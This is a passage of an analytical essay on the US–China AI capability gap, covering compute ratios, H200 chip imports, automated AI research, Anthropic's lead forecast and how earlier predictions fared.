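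| | United States | Available to Chinese companies | Ratio | Lag at g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, including rented chips | 14 million | 2.5 million | 6 | 6 months |
| End of 2028, no renting | 137 million | 4.7 million | 29 | 12 months |
| End of 2028, renting 3 to 5% of the world's compute | 137 million | 11 to 14 million | 10 to 12 | 8 to 9 months |

Chinese companies probably rent about 3 to 5% of the world's compute now. The capability lag would grow by two or three months if they keep that share, and by about six months if they lose all of it. The projection leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, further smuggling, new legal imports and China's smaller chip designers, so the US–China compute ratios could easily be off by half. Still, renting matters more than anything Huawei is likely to achieve over the projection period, since doubling Huawei's output would lower the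 ratio only from 29 to 18.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

Legal imports could change these numbers quickly, and for most of 2026 Beijing has done more than Washington to limit them. Washington licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case and has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also charges a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

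Supporters of export controls had expected far larger sales. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

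Actual deliveries have been tiny by comparison. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August. By November, about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

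On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 25 and planned no more shipments. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips, so that quarter's sales can't account for the whole stockpile of 600,000. That figure comes from two anonymous sources and may include chips that Nvidia hasn't yet counted as sold.

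Chinese companies clearly want the chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China in October, three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government wants to reduce dependence on American technology. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference where possible.

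The stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of the compute in Huawei's output this year. Beijing could let it in at any time, which would help Chinese companies considerably in 2027. It would matter much less by the end of 2028 because Nvidia is making so many more chips. In the projection without renting, it lowers the ratio only from 29 to 26.

### More chips, more AI researchers

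Automated research could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio never changed, because an advantage in compute would also produce an advantage in methods. A company can run many copies of its best model as agents that write code, design experiments and interpret the results. With ten times the chips, it can run ten times as many agents and still have more compute left for the experiments they propose. Any better methods they find reduce the compute needed to train the next model, and that model is better at research.

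Suppose AI researchers double the leader's yearly improvement in methods, from sixfold to twelvefold, while the follower stays at sixfold and can't copy the new discoveries. The leader's tenfold advantage in effective compute grows to twentyfold after one year and fortyfold after two. By then the capability gap is 14 points instead of 9, and the lag is 11 months instead of 8.

Copying would change this result. If every American method reaches China after four months, as reasoning models did, China already faces an effective ratio of about 18. Doubling the pace of discovery raises that ratio to about 23, where it stays. The gap therefore keeps growing only if the leaders can keep their discoveries secret. Automation might make this easier, because fewer employees would know details they could take to a rival.

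Followers can use the same automated AI researchers if the leaders sell access to them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry with China, says Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own AI research. A leader that wanted to keep the whole research benefit would have to stop selling access to its best models and lose that revenue.

So far, the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is mixed. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more compute and organizational investment.

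The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a very different view in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). It estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot.

The two findings may concern different companies, so they don't directly contradict each other. DeepMind's finding is the better evidence about the past year because it rests on measured progress inside the company, but it is poor evidence about 2027, when the models will be much stronger. DeepMind doesn't seem to have a settled view either. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

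One can expect fast automation without expecting a long American lead. In the earlier scenario by AI Futures Project, China stays only months behind, partly because it steals American methods and finished models. Stealing a model's weights closes the whole capability gap at once, although the thief still needs chips to run the model.

### A lead of one to two years

Anthropic makes the most ambitious claim for a wider gap. In its paper, it argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and the distillation of American models. Chinese companies would then not match an important 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the paper's other scenario, Washington does too little, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through much of the world.

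Anthropic has a lot to gain from these policies, which would hurt its competitors. It also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. Its argument should still be judged on its merits.

The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. At g = 30, that gives a US lead of eight and a half months, even with no help from distillation. A 12-month lead would require a ratio of 30, and a 24-month lead would require 30², or 900. If Chinese companies also learned of every new method four months late, the 11-fold ratio would give a lead of about ten and a half months.

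A lead of about a year is therefore plausible if the policies work, but a two-year lead would need another cause. A sharp slowdown in frontier progress would lengthen the lag in months, but Anthropic expects progress to accelerate. The remaining possibility is automated research, which the paper does rely on. It argues that compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and that AI models will increasingly do this work themselves. However, nobody has yet measured an effect large enough to produce a two-year lead.

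Some of what Anthropic asked for has since happened. The November rule restricts renting, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. Chinese models trained during 2027 should give a first indication of whether these measures lengthen the lag.

Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, said at the AGI-Next conference in January that the gap might already be widening. His reason was that American companies had many unreleased models. Anthropic's decision three months later to withhold Mythos Preview gave his claim some support. But his argument is about what benchmarks miss today, and it would hold even if the compute ratio never changed.

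Researchers at the same conference, who know the chip shortage first-hand, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, eWeek reports. One speaker thought even this might be very optimistic. A low chance of overtaking doesn't mean the gap will widen, since a company could stay six months behind for five years without overtaking anyone. Tencent's Yao Shunyu was more hopeful, pointing to electric cars, where Chinese companies had come to lead the world fairly quickly.

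### What could stop the gap from growing

Chinese chips are unlikely to stop the ratio from growing before 2028, but they might reverse the trend later. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60% this year to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. By comparison, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that China's chip development has advanced alongside tighter American controls, and notes that some developers have begun to train models on Chinese chips. The controls may well have increased demand for those chips, but China's big programmes to replace foreign semiconductors began years before the controls, so it is hard to know how much of the progress the controls caused.

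The size of the compute gap after 2028 is less certain. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case for China's memory makers, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 12 times its 2028 output using Chinese HBM. Nvidia's output grows about fourfold between 2026 and 2028. If Nvidia kept to that pace, the ratio of its yearly output to Huawei's would fall quickly, but Nvidia would still produce far more.

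Huawei also has to make its chips easier to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More use by Chinese developers should help, because they will find faults that Huawei can fix. Huawei also plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, which could partly make up for each chip's weakness, but it has not published the figures needed to judge how well the connections will work.

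Greater efficiency might also keep the capability gap small. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind thinks a small lab with good taste can reduce the compute needed for a frontier model, even if it can't afford to serve one. To offset a growing compute ratio this way, though, Chinese companies would have to keep increasing their efficiency advantage over American ones. So far that advantage appears to have shrunk, since Kimi K3 made up for less of its compute disadvantage than R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did.

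Domestic constraints could also slow the American build-out. The biggest technology companies are spending $670 billion this year, about 2% of US GDP, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. If the growth of American training runs fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while Chinese ones kept growing fivefold, an eight-month lag would shrink to seven months after one year and four months after two years.

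To keep up that pace, China would need far more chips than it can make, so the lag probably wouldn't shrink so quickly. China has plenty of cheap electricity, but for now its companies don't have enough chips to use it. American companies can also build abroad, and the Gulf states are offering them energy and money.

A deliberate American slowdown would narrow the gap faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If Chinese companies didn't wait, each delay could shorten the American lead by up to two or three months, and two delays could use up most of a six-month lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could continue other research while they waited. Parrack thinks the United States can slow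 down and still stay ahead because of its large compute advantage.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expected in *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (2024) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would turn the "chip war" into a "cloud war". He was right about the cloud war, since Chinese companies now rent a large part of their compute and the US government is trying to stop them.

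The forecast about the gap has been less accurate. The Chinese lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and most estimates for 2026 are between three and eight months. Many reports in 2026 described the gap as narrowing. In April, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Stanford's findings. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg analysis in which the best American systems were still ahead.

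The evidence favors Xu more when only China's strongest releases are compared. DeepSeek's R1 was 3 ECI points behind OpenAI's o1 when it was released in January 2025. Kimi K3 was about 6 points below the trend line for American frontier models when it came out in July 2026. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that the gap has been closing since R1.

Lennart Heim erred in the opposite direction by forecasting that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025. When Epoch AI's series ended that December, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old. Heim supports export controls, so he had no obvious reason to overstate Chinese progress. His larger argument is about deployment and doesn't depend on Chinese models having caught up.

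The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot released K3 about a week later, which was embarrassing for SemiAnalysis, but the statement was literally correct because K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, then said that Moonshot's talent and research had made up for much of its compute deficit. He also pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, so K3 is not a clean test of what a company can do without those chips.

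In November 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who doubted that China was about to overtake the United States, proposed two tests: whether the world's best AI data centre would be in mainland China within 12 months, and whether people would be using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks within 18 months because it was undeniably better. Neither happened. Huawei's large Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the biggest American data centre, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models as the second deadline approached. But the tests could only show whether China had overtaken the United States, so they can't distinguish a steady gap from a growing one.

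Forecasts of Chinese chips have been wrong in both directions. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth within a generation if they kept improving as fast as before, though they warned that export controls were an obstacle. Huawei's next chip, the 950PR, had half the bandwidth of its predecessor. Their main forecast, that manufacturing would hold China back, has been much more accurate.

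Supporters of the controls have tended to underestimate Huawei's output. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 140,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 880,000, largely because Huawei found more foreign memory and used slower substitutes. McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But Nvidia grew so quickly that the extra chips hardly affected Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. McGuire's aggressive case for 2026 put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output, almost exactly Epoch AI's current estimate.

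McGuire was less accurate about Chinese behaviour. He cited a forecast that investment by China's cloud companies would stay largely flat, but Rhodium Group now expects China's AI investment to double this year. He also said Beijing's refusal to import Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing has kept most of those out too.
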